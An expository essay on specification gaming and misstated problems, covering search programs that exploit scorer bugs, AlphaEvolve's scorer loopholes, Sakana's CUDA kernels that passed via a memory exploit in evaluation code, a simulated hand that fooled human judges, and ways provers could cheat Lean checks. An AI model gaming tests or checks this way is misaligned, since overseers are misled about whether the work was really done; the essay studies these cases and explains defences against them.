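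*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this story and 31 others. Feldt could find no bug in the breeding program, so he suspected the simulator. The winning programs braked with a force larger than the biggest number the simulator could store. The stored value rolled over to zero, much as an old car's odometer goes from 99,999 to 0, so the simulator recorded no stress and the programs received a perfect score.

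Feldt's method is one version of search by trial and score:

1. Start with some candidates, which may be very bad.
2. Run each candidate and have a scorer grade it with a number.
3. Keep the candidates with the best scores and discard the rest.
4. Make altered copies of the ones that are left, and go back to step 2.

Candidates survive on their score alone, so a candidate that exploits a flaw in the scorer can do as well as one that performs the task. Lehman and colleagues point out that exploiting a flaw is often easier. A candidate needed only a very large number to cause the overflow, while good braking takes a well-judged sequence of pressures.

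An automated search is also more likely to find a scoring bug because it tries more candidates. Suppose one candidate in a million triggers a bug. An engineer who tests the scorer on a thousand candidates will almost certainly miss it. A search that grades ten million will find it about ten times, and once is enough, because the search keeps that candidate and breeds new ones from it. The engineer will also tend to test sensible candidates, and so is unlikely to try braking an aircraft with unlimited force.

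People use these searches because they find solutions that a sensible person wouldn't have tried. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare two such surprises. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that astonished expert players, the 37th of the second game. In the other, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

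Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". AlphaGo's specified objective was to win, which is also what its makers wanted, so an unexpected way of winning was welcome. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong search may find a flaw that a weak one misses, so specifications have to improve along with the algorithms.

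### Jumping creatures and a boat race

Feldt's simulator miscalculated, but in another of the stories the score was measured correctly and the search still twice found ways to score well without doing the task. Peter Krcah was breeding simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Many creatures about 15 cm tall learned to jump about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that stood still.

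Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started out lowest, so a tower could no longer score well by standing still. Some of the new creatures were again extremely tall, but their scores were nearly ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air as it somersaulted.

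GenProg repairs programs by evolving altered versions of them and scoring each version with tests. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each version's output with correct answers stored in files. One version deleted the files, and because of the way the test was written, it and every other version then got perfect scores.

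The best-known case comes from the video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing a boat race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company used the score to train a program by reinforcement learning, assuming it would reflect performance in the race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn the boat in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

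OpenAI suggested having such programs imitate human players, collecting human judgements of their play, or having them infer the usual aim of a racing game from many similar games. It warned that the last approach could also fail, because a program trained on games where driving off the road hardly matters might treat it as unimportant in a setting where it matters more.

### One hundred graphs and the lines between them

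In newer systems, a language model writes the altered copies, so the changes are informed guesses rather than random. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tested one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, on 67 mathematical problems. The system evolves programs that search for mathematical objects, and the user supplies the scorer.

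AlphaEvolve did well on several problems. One was to place as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but failed to find them in months of trying. AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days, with some advice about what the answer probably looked like. This problem leaves little to exploit because a computer can check all 227,920 triples of points using whole numbers.

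On other problems, Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the way they had set a problem up. It happened on the first problem they attempted, where the scorer estimated areas under curves numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function for which the estimate was wrong, and so got impossibly high scores.

The clearest example is a problem about graphs, which here are sets of points with lines, called edges, joining some of the pairs. The *edge density* ρ is the share of pairs joined by an edge. The *triangle density* is the share of triples in which all three pairs are joined. The problem is to find the lowest triangle density that a very large graph can have for every ρ.

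The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer, and the group wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. Up to ρ = 1/2 the answer is zero, because one can divide the points into two halves and draw edges only from one half to the other. After that the curve rises in a series of arcs that bulge upwards and meet at corners, at ρ = 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. On the first arc, the lowest possible triangle density is

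(1 − *s*)(2 + *s*)² / 18, where *s* = √(4 − 6ρ).

A scorer cannot try every value of ρ, so the group asked AlphaEvolve for 100 graphs. Each graph gives a point on a chart of triangle density against edge density. The scorer joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. AlphaEvolve had to make that area as small as possible.

The result was smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, which is impossible. AlphaEvolve had spaced its graphs so that the straight lines between them ran below the curve's arcs. With one graph at each end of the first arc, for example, the area under the line is about 5 per cent less than the area under the arc. All the graphs were genuine, but the scorer wrongly treated every point on the line between two possible points as possible too.

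To rebuild the scorer, the group used two facts about what can happen between the points:

- Removing edges never creates a triangle. A graph therefore guarantees that its triangle density, or a lower one, is possible at every smaller ρ.
- In a graph with *n* points, a new edge completes at most *n* − 2 triangles, one with each of the other points. In terms of densities, raising ρ by some amount raises the triangle density by at most three times that amount.

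From each graph's point, the new scorer draws a level line to the left and a line with slope 3 to the right. At every ρ it then takes the lowest of all these lines. If AlphaEvolve submits only the two graphs at the ends of the first arc, the scorers compare like this:

| Edge density | Lowest triangle density possible | First scorer | Rebuilt scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.583 | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
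| 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

The second scorer is too harsh in the middle, where the first was too generous, so leaving a gap now worsens the score and submitting more graphs that lie on the arc improves it. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve converged on the right curve.

Mark Drela's wings had the same weakness at speeds between the ones he had specified, so he had to add more. The group could keep to 100 graphs because it knew a limit on how fast the curve can rise, but Drela had no similar limit for drag.

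The group had made the task harder by asking only for 100 lists of numbers, without naming the problem, so AlphaEvolve's language model could hardly have worked out what they meant. But telling the model what is meant is not enough either. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the goal is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an *n* × *n* grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The group asked for a method that works for every *n*, but the scorer tested only perfect squares. The resulting programs were optimal for perfect squares and unreliable for other numbers. The instructions affect which programs the language model proposes, but AlphaEvolve still selects among them by score.

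### The AI CUDA Engineer

AI models run on graphics processors, where small programs called *kernels* do the arithmetic. In February 2025 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster kernels in CUDA, the chip maker Nvidia's programming system. A kernel was supposed to give the same output as existing code in less time, and the scorer checked the output and measured the time.

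Import AI (2025), Jack Clark's newsletter, quotes Sakana's claim that its kernels ran as much as 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one reader who tried the kernels measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found that the code was subtly wrong. He added that Sakana had run its timing test twice with wildly different results, which should have made the company "stop and think".

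Sakana published a correction within days. Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* records that the company thanked a reader, @main_horse, for helping to identify that the system had found a way to "cheat". In the statement, reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana explained that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system had also found other exploits in the tasks. Sakana apologised and promised to revise its paper and results.

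Sakana's exploit was probably similar to one described in Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. KernelBench is a widely used set of tasks for AI-written kernels, and its makers have seen some kernels that do nothing at all. The scorer reads the output from a part of memory that still holds the right answer from an earlier calculation, so the kernel passes, and it is extremely fast because it does no work.

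David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, then said preliminary results put the gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report. A gain of that size is a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times, instead of up to 100 times. The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), came out in September with a new scorer that tests each kernel on several kinds of input and from several starting states.

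AI systems have since become good at this task. *CUDA Agent* (2026) reports a system whose kernels were correct on 98.8 per cent of KernelBench's tasks. On tasks that chain several operations, its kernels ran 2.8 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's compiler. So Sakana was right that AI could speed up kernels, but the speedup was much smaller than it had announced.

### Exact arithmetic

Exact arithmetic would have prevented Feldt's overflow. Computers usually store a number to about 16 digits, and rounding can hide a small violation of a rule, such as a value just below zero where negative values are forbidden. A program can avoid this by using fractions of whole numbers. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast scorer that rounded, which they called leaky, with a slower one that used fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use fractions and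 extra digits throughout.

Slower scoring means testing fewer candidates in the same time, and requiring exactness can also narrow the search. In a problem about how often points and lines can meet, the group avoided rounding by allowing only points with whole-number coordinates, which excluded arrangements that don't fit on such a grid.

Exact arithmetic doesn't correct a scorer that measures the wrong thing. Krcah could have calculated the height of the creature's foot to a thousand digits and still bred pole-vaulters. A formal proof, which a computer checks step by step, has the same limit because it can establish only the statement somebody wrote down.

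### Stricter scorers

When a scorer cannot check everything, its designer can make it err against the candidate, as the rebuilt triangle scorer does. Georgiev and colleagues did the same in a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get round the corners of a corridor. Their scorer counted only the small cells of the object that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. The new design had a guaranteed volume of 1.81 and a best estimate of 1.84. The two earlier designs had volumes of about 1.74 and 1.77, so the new one would be a record even by the lower figure.

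Bérczi's *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) treats the scorer as the specification of the problem, so changing the scorer changes the meaning of the experiment. Many of the objects Bérczi studies stay essentially the same when their parts are relabelled, but a program can score well by exploiting particular labels. The scorer therefore relabels each test case at random several times and counts only the worst result. Bérczi ran about ten separate experiments on each problem and closed loopholes between them. This is sensible, but the search itself was then the main way of finding weaknesses in the scorer, and a loophole that no run had used could still be there.

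A theorem suggests that there will usually be a way to raise the specified reward while lowering the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards *unhackable* if a change in behaviour that raises one can never lower the other. It proves that, if a program can choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards that rank behaviours differently are unhackable only when one of them is the same for every behaviour. Rewards of this kind are like slopes, and if two slopes face even slightly different ways, there is always a direction that goes up one and down the other. The theorem doesn't establish how much harm such a step does or whether a search will take it, and when there are only finitely many behaviours to choose from, useful unhackable pairs always exist.

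Kernel developers have also tried to keep agents from changing the scorer. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), the AI agents may edit only the kernel, while the scorer, the data and the reference code stay fixed. This restriction would not by itself have stopped the GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files or the kernels that picked up old answers from memory, because they did so while running. Testing on varied inputs may not stop kernels from reusing old answers either. If the scorer computes the right answer to each new input just before it runs the kernel, the answer left in memory will be right every time. To prevent this, the scorer has to clear the memory or run the kernel before computing the answer.

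### Looking at surprising scores

Feldt, Krcah and Georgiev's group each noticed a score that looked too good, and found the flaw by examining how it had been achieved. Such scores are easiest to spot when there is a known limit. Georgiev's group knew at once that its triangle score was impossible, because it contradicted Razborov's theorem. For kernels, the limit is the speed of the hardware, and *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) lists a new benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, that compares kernels with that limit. Suspicious scores are harder to spot on most open problems, which have no known limit or only a distant one.

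A surprising score can also be correct. Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants made an inequality about polynomials true, and used AlphaEvolve to confirm it. Its results indicated that slightly more pairs worked. When they examined the polynomials it had used, they found that they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions, that the roots must add up to zero. Their reasoning had relied on a case where all the roots are real and have the same absolute value, and an odd number of such roots cannot add up to zero. Tang later proved the two inequalities that this finding suggested. If the group had assumed that AlphaEvolve was exploiting the scorer again, and had tightened the scorer until the extra pairs disappeared, they would have missed their mistake.

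In another problem, the score was correct but less significant than it seemed. The group wanted sets of numbers with few different sums and products, and cared about what happens as the sets grow without limit. AlphaEvolve's sets slightly beat the usual construction, but after analysing them, the group concluded that the advantage came from the sets' small size and would disappear in larger ones.

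A person doesn't have time to read everything. Bérczi's runs typically produced more than 5,000 candidates each, and he relied partly on summaries written by a language model to spot mistakes. Looking at the result can also mislead. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that human judges were training to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the judges to be grasping the object.

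People also check a result only when it surprises them. Sakana's kernels attracted attention because they were supposedly up to 100 times as fast. An exploit that made a kernel seem 20 per cent faster would have fallen within the range that Ha later gave for the real gains.

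## AI proofs of statements that were not the ones intended

AlphaEvolve could appear to beat a theorem because its scorer made a mathematical mistake. Such mistakes are very rare in a *proof checker*, a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematicians have little reason to doubt a proof that a checker has accepted, whether a person or an AI system wrote it, but it may still prove something other than what they wanted to know.

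### What Lean checks

Much of this work uses Lean, a programming language with a proof checker built in. A proof in Lean comes about like this:

1. Somebody writes the statement in Lean, using definitions from Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics. The word "sorry" stands where the proof should go.
2. A person or an AI system replaces "sorry" with a proof.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks them all.

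A dishonest prover could redefine a word in the conjecture so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, add an assumption, or switch off Lean's kernel, which checks proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark of 68 open problems, guards against this with a program called Comparator. Comparator holds a trusted copy of each statement and requires the submission to prove exactly that statement, with the same definitions and only Lean's three standard axioms. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

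These measures protect the statement from the prover, but they don't catch a mistake in the trusted copy. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) states that acceptance "does not by itself establish that the encoding matches the intended theorem". In the terms used for the A320, a proof checker can verify a proof of the formal statement, but it can't validate that the statement is the one intended.

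Even simple arithmetic can be ambiguous in a formal statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements maintained by Google DeepMind, gives the example of a problem that asks for the value of 1 / 2 * 2. The answer is 1 if the numbers are fractions, but 0 if they are whole numbers, because Lean's whole-number division rounds 1 / 2 down to 0. Lean determines the type of number only after processing both sides of the equation, so a solver could get either answer accepted. The collection prevents this by fixing the type in advance.

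A solver could use a cruder trick on problems that ask for a value. If a problem asks for the smallest number with some property, the solver could answer "the smallest number with that property" and prove that this is correct. Lean can check the proof, but a person has to judge whether the answer is informative.

### Thirteen answers out of 63

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems scattered through his papers. Thomas Bloom, who co-created the benchmark above, has collected them on a website since 2023. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia wrote its proofs in mathematical prose. Its own checker, which also worked in prose, discarded the weak ones, and mathematicians graded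 the rest.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that Aletheia's checker thought might be correct | 212 |
| Solutions that people could definitely grade | 200 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended problem | 13 |

(The other 12 of the 212 were ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended.)

Of the 63 correct solutions, 50 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Many of these questions were trivial. Feng and colleagues traced most of the misreadings to technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. The *convolution* of two sequences, for example, combines their terms in pairs. Its value at 6 comes from the positions that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, under one convention, and from those that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3, under another. Bloom's site explains which conventions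 it follows, but the team had not passed these explanations on to Aletheia. Doing so would presumably have prevented many of the 50 misreadings with very little effort.

It would not have helped with the rest, where the problem was worded wrongly because someone had miscopied it or left out a condition, sometimes on the website and sometimes in Erdős's own papers. The slowest part of the project was checking whether each correct solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. Feng and colleagues point out that formal proof would not have helped with either check.

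Only four of the 13 seemed new, and two of those settled just part of a problem. AI systems have since solved much harder Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. But better provers don't correct the wording, and they will also solve more of the misworded problems.

### A condition that Erdős left out

Problem 75 is the most instructive case, because Aletheia's solution was correct and non-trivial. The problem concerns graphs, like the triangle problem that AlphaEvolve worked on. The *chromatic number* of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that joined points always have different colours. An *independent set* is a set of points with no lines between them.

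An infinite graph can need infinitely many colours, and there are different sizes of infinity. The smallest is ℵ₀, the size of the set of whole numbers, and the next is ℵ₁. The problem on the website was whether a graph can need ℵ₁ colours while all its finite pieces contain very large independent sets. More exactly, for every ε > 0, every piece with a large enough number *n* of points must have an independent set of more than *n*^(1−ε) points.

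Aletheia answered yes:

1. A theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020 lets one choose any function *f*. It then supplies a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours, but in which a piece needing *k* colours (for *k* of 3 or more) has at least *f*(*k* − 3) points.
2. Aletheia chose *f*(*x*) = 2^(2^*x*), which grows extremely fast. A piece with *n* points then needs at most log₂ log₂ *n* + 3 colours. For 65,536 points that is 7.
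3. Points of the same colour form an independent set, so the commonest colour gives one with at least *n* / (log₂ log₂ *n* + 3) points.
4. The number being divided by grows more slowly than any power of *n*, so for large *n* the result is more than *n*^(1−ε).

Every step of the proof is sound, but the team learned from outside experts that the graph should also have only ℵ₁ points. A graph that needs ℵ₁ colours has at least ℵ₁ points and can have far more, and neither Bloom's website nor the theorem set a limit. The site had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős forgot the condition. He included it in a joint paper from 1982 and in another paper from 1995.

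The 1995 paper with the slip also contains a stronger version of the problem, in which every finite piece of the graph must have an independent set containing a fixed share of its points. A different Google DeepMind model also solved this version, with some repairs by the team and a standard extra assumption about infinite sets. Its graph has pairs (*x*, *y*) as points, with *x* before *y* in some ordering, and joins (*x*, *y*) to (*y*, *z*). One can find a large independent set among *n* pairs by tossing a coin for each element in them and keeping the pairs whose first element came up heads and whose second came up tails. No two kept pairs can be joined, because their shared element would have to be both heads and tails. Each pair has a one-in-four chance of being kept, so some outcome of the tosses keeps at least a quarter of them.

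The argument is neat, but the graph has more than ℵ₁ points. Erdős and his co-authors had published essentially the same argument in 1982. A reader who knew that paper could have inferred, in the way Grice described, that Erdős was asking for something else, since people don't usually pose as open a question they have already answered. Most readers had no such clue, and the proof looked like real mathematics, so it didn't raise the suspicion that a one-line solution to an old problem would.

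### Settling the question after the answer

An AI system answered problem 728 before people had decided what the question was. The problem is to find how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)! exactly, where the factorial *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Read literally, this is easy. If *a* and *b* both equal *n*, the two expressions are the same, so one divides the other, and *a* + *b* − *n* is *n*, which can be as large as one likes. Erdős obviously wanted to exclude answers like this, but the wording on the website didn't show exactly how.

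Sothanaphan (2026) describes what happened next in an appendix to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof of one version of the problem. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, had supplied the argument, and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, had translated it into Lean. Participants in the website's forum discussed what Erdős had probably meant and agreed that the proof was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the version they had identified as the intended one. It could, and Aristotle produced a second proof on 6 January.

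The final theorem requires *a* and *b* to lie between ε*n* and (1 − ε)*n*, for any ε below a half, which rules out the easy answer. It shows that *a* + *b* − *n* can lie between any two fixed multiples of log *n* for infinitely many choices of *a*, *b* and *n*. Sothanaphan describes this as the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully solved by AI on its own. Lean had accepted the first proof too, and only people on the forum could tell that it didn't solve the intended problem.

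Erdős is dead, so mathematicians have to guess what he meant. When a problem in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark had several possible readings, Bloom chose the one that best captured the problem's "spirit", which was usually the hardest. This is a reasonable rule because Erdős liked hard problems, but it is still a guess, and the answer can depend on which reading is chosen. Part of problem 741, for example, depends on what "density" means. The density of a set is the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. Mathematicians calculate this share up to some limit and then raise the limit, but the share may keep rising and falling instead of settling down. The highest level it keeps returning to is called the upper density, and the lowest is called the lower density. An AI agent disproved the statement for densities that settle down and proved it for upper densities, but nobody knows whether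 it is true for lower densities.

### Where formal statements go wrong

A *misformalisation* is a formal statement that does not say what the mathematician meant. *Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalisations into three levels. At the translation level, the original text is clear and correct and the person writing the Lean version gets it wrong. An underspecified original is accurate but leaves something unsaid. At the source level, the original itself differs from what its author intended. Contributors to the collection have repaired 291 misformalisations:

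| Level | Type of error | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misreading Lean's grammar, such as its use of brackets | 9 |
| Translation | Misunderstanding how Lean defines something | 103 |
| Translation | Misstating the text, for example by dropping a condition | 140 |
| Underspecified | Missing a convention that experts take for granted | 23 |
| Source | A change that crept in as people repeated the problem | 15 |
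| Source | A mathematical mistake in the original | 1 |

One translation error concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as *x*² + 3*x* + 5. The Lean version required every coefficient to be odd, but in Lean this polynomial also has coefficients for *x*³, *x*⁴ and so on, all equal to zero, and zero is even. No polynomial could qualify, so any claim about all such polynomials was automatically true. The corrected version checks coefficients only up to the highest power that occurs in the polynomial.

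In problem 1054, Erdős asked whether a certain ratio *f*(*n*)/*n* gets arbitrarily large as *n* varies. A misplaced bracket in the Lean version changed the question to whether the ratio *equals* infinity for infinitely many *n*. It never does, because it is a ratio of two ordinary numbers.

The underspecified example comes from a list of open problems by the mathematician Ben Green. He asked about two sets of whole numbers between 1 and *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 members, and whether some number from the first set and some number from the second must add up to a composite number (a product of smaller numbers). The Lean version covered every *N* from 1 upwards. For *N* = 1, both sets can only be {1}, and the only possible sum is 2, which is prime. Green was asking about large *N*, which number theorists would understand without being told.

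The error in problem 918 came from its source. The problem is whether a graph with ℵ₂ points (ℵ₂ is the infinity after ℵ₁) can need ℵ₂ colours when every part of it with ℵ₁ points needs at most ℵ₀. Erdős and András Hajnal stated it that way in 1968, but Erdős left out "at most" in a 1969 paper. The answer to the question as printed in 1969 is no, because a part of a graph may omit lines as well as points. One can take ℵ₁ points and no lines, and that part needs one colour instead of ℵ₀. Problem 728 is the only mathematical mistake in the table.

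Translation errors make up 87 per cent of the repairs, but the table includes only errors that somebody found. Anyone who reads Lean can compare a formal statement with the text beside it, but finding a fault in the text requires knowledge of the subject. Aletheia worked from the text without translating it into Lean, and 50 of its 63 correct solutions still did not address the intended problem. Underspecified and faulty original problem statements are therefore probably more common than the table suggests.

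### Using provers to find bad statements

The collection's maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, on its statements, including those of unsolved problems. AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement. When it succeeds on a problem that has been open for decades, someone checks how, and the usual explanation is that the problem was misformalised. A prover would find the *N* = 1 case in Green's problem almost immediately, much as a search finds a bug in its scorer, but here the maintainers want such errors to be found. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to one reading of problem 918 in this way.

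Contributors also add easy statements with known answers. If a prover can disprove one known to be true, one of the definitions is wrong. More than a third of the collection consists of tests like these and basic facts about new definitions. Some corrections also lead to changes in the original sources. Attempts to write problem 978 in Lean showed that it needed several extra conditions, and the wording on Bloom's site now includes them.

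The method works best on mistakes that make a statement very easy to prove or disprove. It would probably not have exposed problem 75, whose faulty version took a recent theorem to solve. It can also miss unprovable statements. The maintainers audited 100 randomly chosen statements from the collection, excluding open problems, and found that 14 did not match the originals. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard. Four were impossible to prove as written, yet AlphaProof had not disproved any of the 100 in repeated runs. The other three were weaker than the originals, so a system could get credit for proving an easier theorem.

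*Formal Conjectures* gives 14 per cent as a lower bound, even after compulsory review by people who know both Lean and the mathematics. It concludes that the effect on its test scores is minimal, which is fair, since only three of the errors could inflate a score. The errors matter more to someone who wants to rely on one of the 14 theorems. An error can also be harmless. The Lean version of problem 124 contained an extra assumption by mistake, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the proof also covered the statement without it.

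Writing the formal statement before there is a proof helps, because nobody can then adjust the statement, deliberately or not, to suit the proof. When news came in 2026 of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, the collection already contained a formal statement of the conjecture, and a Lean proof confirmed the counterexample against it. The collection also already contained the Navier–Stokes problem.

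### Navier–Stokes and the external force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* − νΔ*u* + ∇*p* = *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure and ν its viscosity, or internal friction. The second equation says that the fluid cannot be compressed, and *f* is any external force, such as gravity. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so it would be a breakdown of the equations. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. Its official statement, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, accepts a proof of any one of four alternatives:

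- **A.** In unbounded space, with no external force, a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth.
- **B.** The same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- **C.** In unbounded space, some smooth starting flow and some smooth external force lead to a breakdown.
- **D.** The same happens for some flow that repeats periodically.

A and C could both be true if fluids always stay smooth without an outside force but can break down under a carefully chosen one. Each side has the easier version of its task, because a proof of smoothness only has to cover the case with no force, and a proof of breakdown can use any smooth force.

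On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its AI agents had proved statements C and D. In their solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches, and its speed grows without limit while the total energy stays finite.

C would be trivial if the force did not have to be smooth. One could take any incompressible flow that speeds up to infinity, put it into the left-hand side of the first equation and call the result the force. That force would normally become infinite too. Fefferman foresaw this loophole and closed it by requiring the force to be smooth, so the agents had to find a flow in which the huge terms on the left almost cancel and leave only a smooth force.

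OpenAI also published a Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that people still have to check whether a Lean statement is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove. OpenAI took its statement from the Formal Conjectures collection and changed only technical details such as notation. Fefferman told the magazine that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved".

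Other experts were less satisfied. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepted that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem, but told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that "the most important problem is unsolved". Most specialists had thought of the problem without an external force, because they wanted to know whether a fluid's own motion can make it break down. On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that case, because the breakdown disappears when the force is removed. Silvestre took this to show that the version with a force "was different from the problem we really wanted to solve".

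Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing the approach that includes a force, and Córdoba disagreed that it was unnatural. He pointed out that every fluid we know of is under some external force, so including one makes complete sense. That is true of forces in general, but the one in the proof is extremely contrived, and Howlett reports that nothing like it could occur in the real world.

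Howlett also writes that the language model in a sense found and exploited a loophole in the question. This gives the model too much credit or blame, because OpenAI had given the agents all four alternatives, with A and B going to different groups from C and D, and the agents that proved C had done what they were asked. It is also hard to call Fefferman's official statement a misformalisation, since he was delighted with the result. The gap is between his text and what many other mathematicians had taken the problem to be. They had little reason to notice it for 26 years, because nobody could prove any of the four alternatives.

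The version without a force may soon be solved. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic posted a 79-page paper arguing that a fluid can break down with no force. According to *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026), they had not yet released a numerical calculation that the proof depends on. If the proof holds, it will prove C a second time, because a force of zero is smooth.

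## Systems built to work out what the user meant

People on a forum settled what Erdős meant by problem 728 after an AI system had answered a different question. Since the 1960s, programmers have been trying to get computers to work out what people mean.

Warren Teitelman started programming in Fortran in 1960 and was appalled by an error message saying that DIMENSION was misspelled on line 70. He thought that if the compiler could identify the misspelling, it could have accepted the word and carried on. Teitelman recalls in *History of Interlisp* that a remedy occurred to him one night at a teletype whose sticking keys typed some letters twice. Any competent programmer watching over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing, even without knowing what the program was for.

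His remedy was DWIM ("do what I mean"), which became part of Interlisp, a version of the programming language Lisp. He dated it to 1970, but Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* gives 1968, which is more likely because the manual cites a paper of his from 1969.

### How DWIM corrected a program

DWIM started work only when Lisp reached a name it could not interpret:

1. Lisp comes to a function or variable that does not exist. Without DWIM, it would stop and report an error.
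2. DWIM compares the unknown name with a list of names that would make sense there, such as the functions this user often calls.
3. It scores how much each one differs from what the user typed. Common slips, such as a doubled letter or two swapped letters, count as small differences.
4. If the best match is very close, DWIM substitutes it, prints a message and lets the program continue. Otherwise it asks the user.
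5. Where it can, it also corrects the text of the program, so that the same error does not come up again.

*DWIM*, a chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, shows DWIM correcting a short program for calculating factorials. The user has misspelled two function names, typed a 0 and a 9 instead of brackets by not pressing Shift, and added an extra bracket. When the user asks for the factorial of 3, DWIM intervenes five times and the program prints the correct answer, 6.

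Users could run DWIM in TRUSTING mode, where it made most corrections without asking, or in CAUTIOUS mode, where it proposed each one first. Even in CAUTIOUS mode, if the user didn't reply within a set time, DWIM usually made the correction anyway. Teitelman wrote that people would often start a computation, go for coffee, and come back to find it finished with several corrections made.

The manual claimed that DWIM almost never made a wrong correction, and that "no harm is done" when it did, because an error had already occurred and the user would have had to step in anyway. The user could undo DWIM's change and make the right one. Xerox PARC's *DWIM*, the 1983 edition of the chapter, says this "benign quality" is what made DWIM valuable.

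This argument is stronger than it may sound, because DWIM took over only where the literal reading had failed, so it rarely had a working instruction to override. But this also meant that it couldn't help a user who typed the name of the wrong function if that function existed. DWIM would not have kept the vinegar out of George Dantzig's diet either, because a program like his can produce that result with every name spelled correctly.

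The argument also assumes that the user notices a wrong correction. Interlisp's primer for beginners warns that DWIM may mistake an unfamiliar hyphenated name, such as MY-FUNCTION, for a subtraction and rewrite the program to subtract FUNCTION from MY. A user who is away from the terminal when this happens may not find out for some time.

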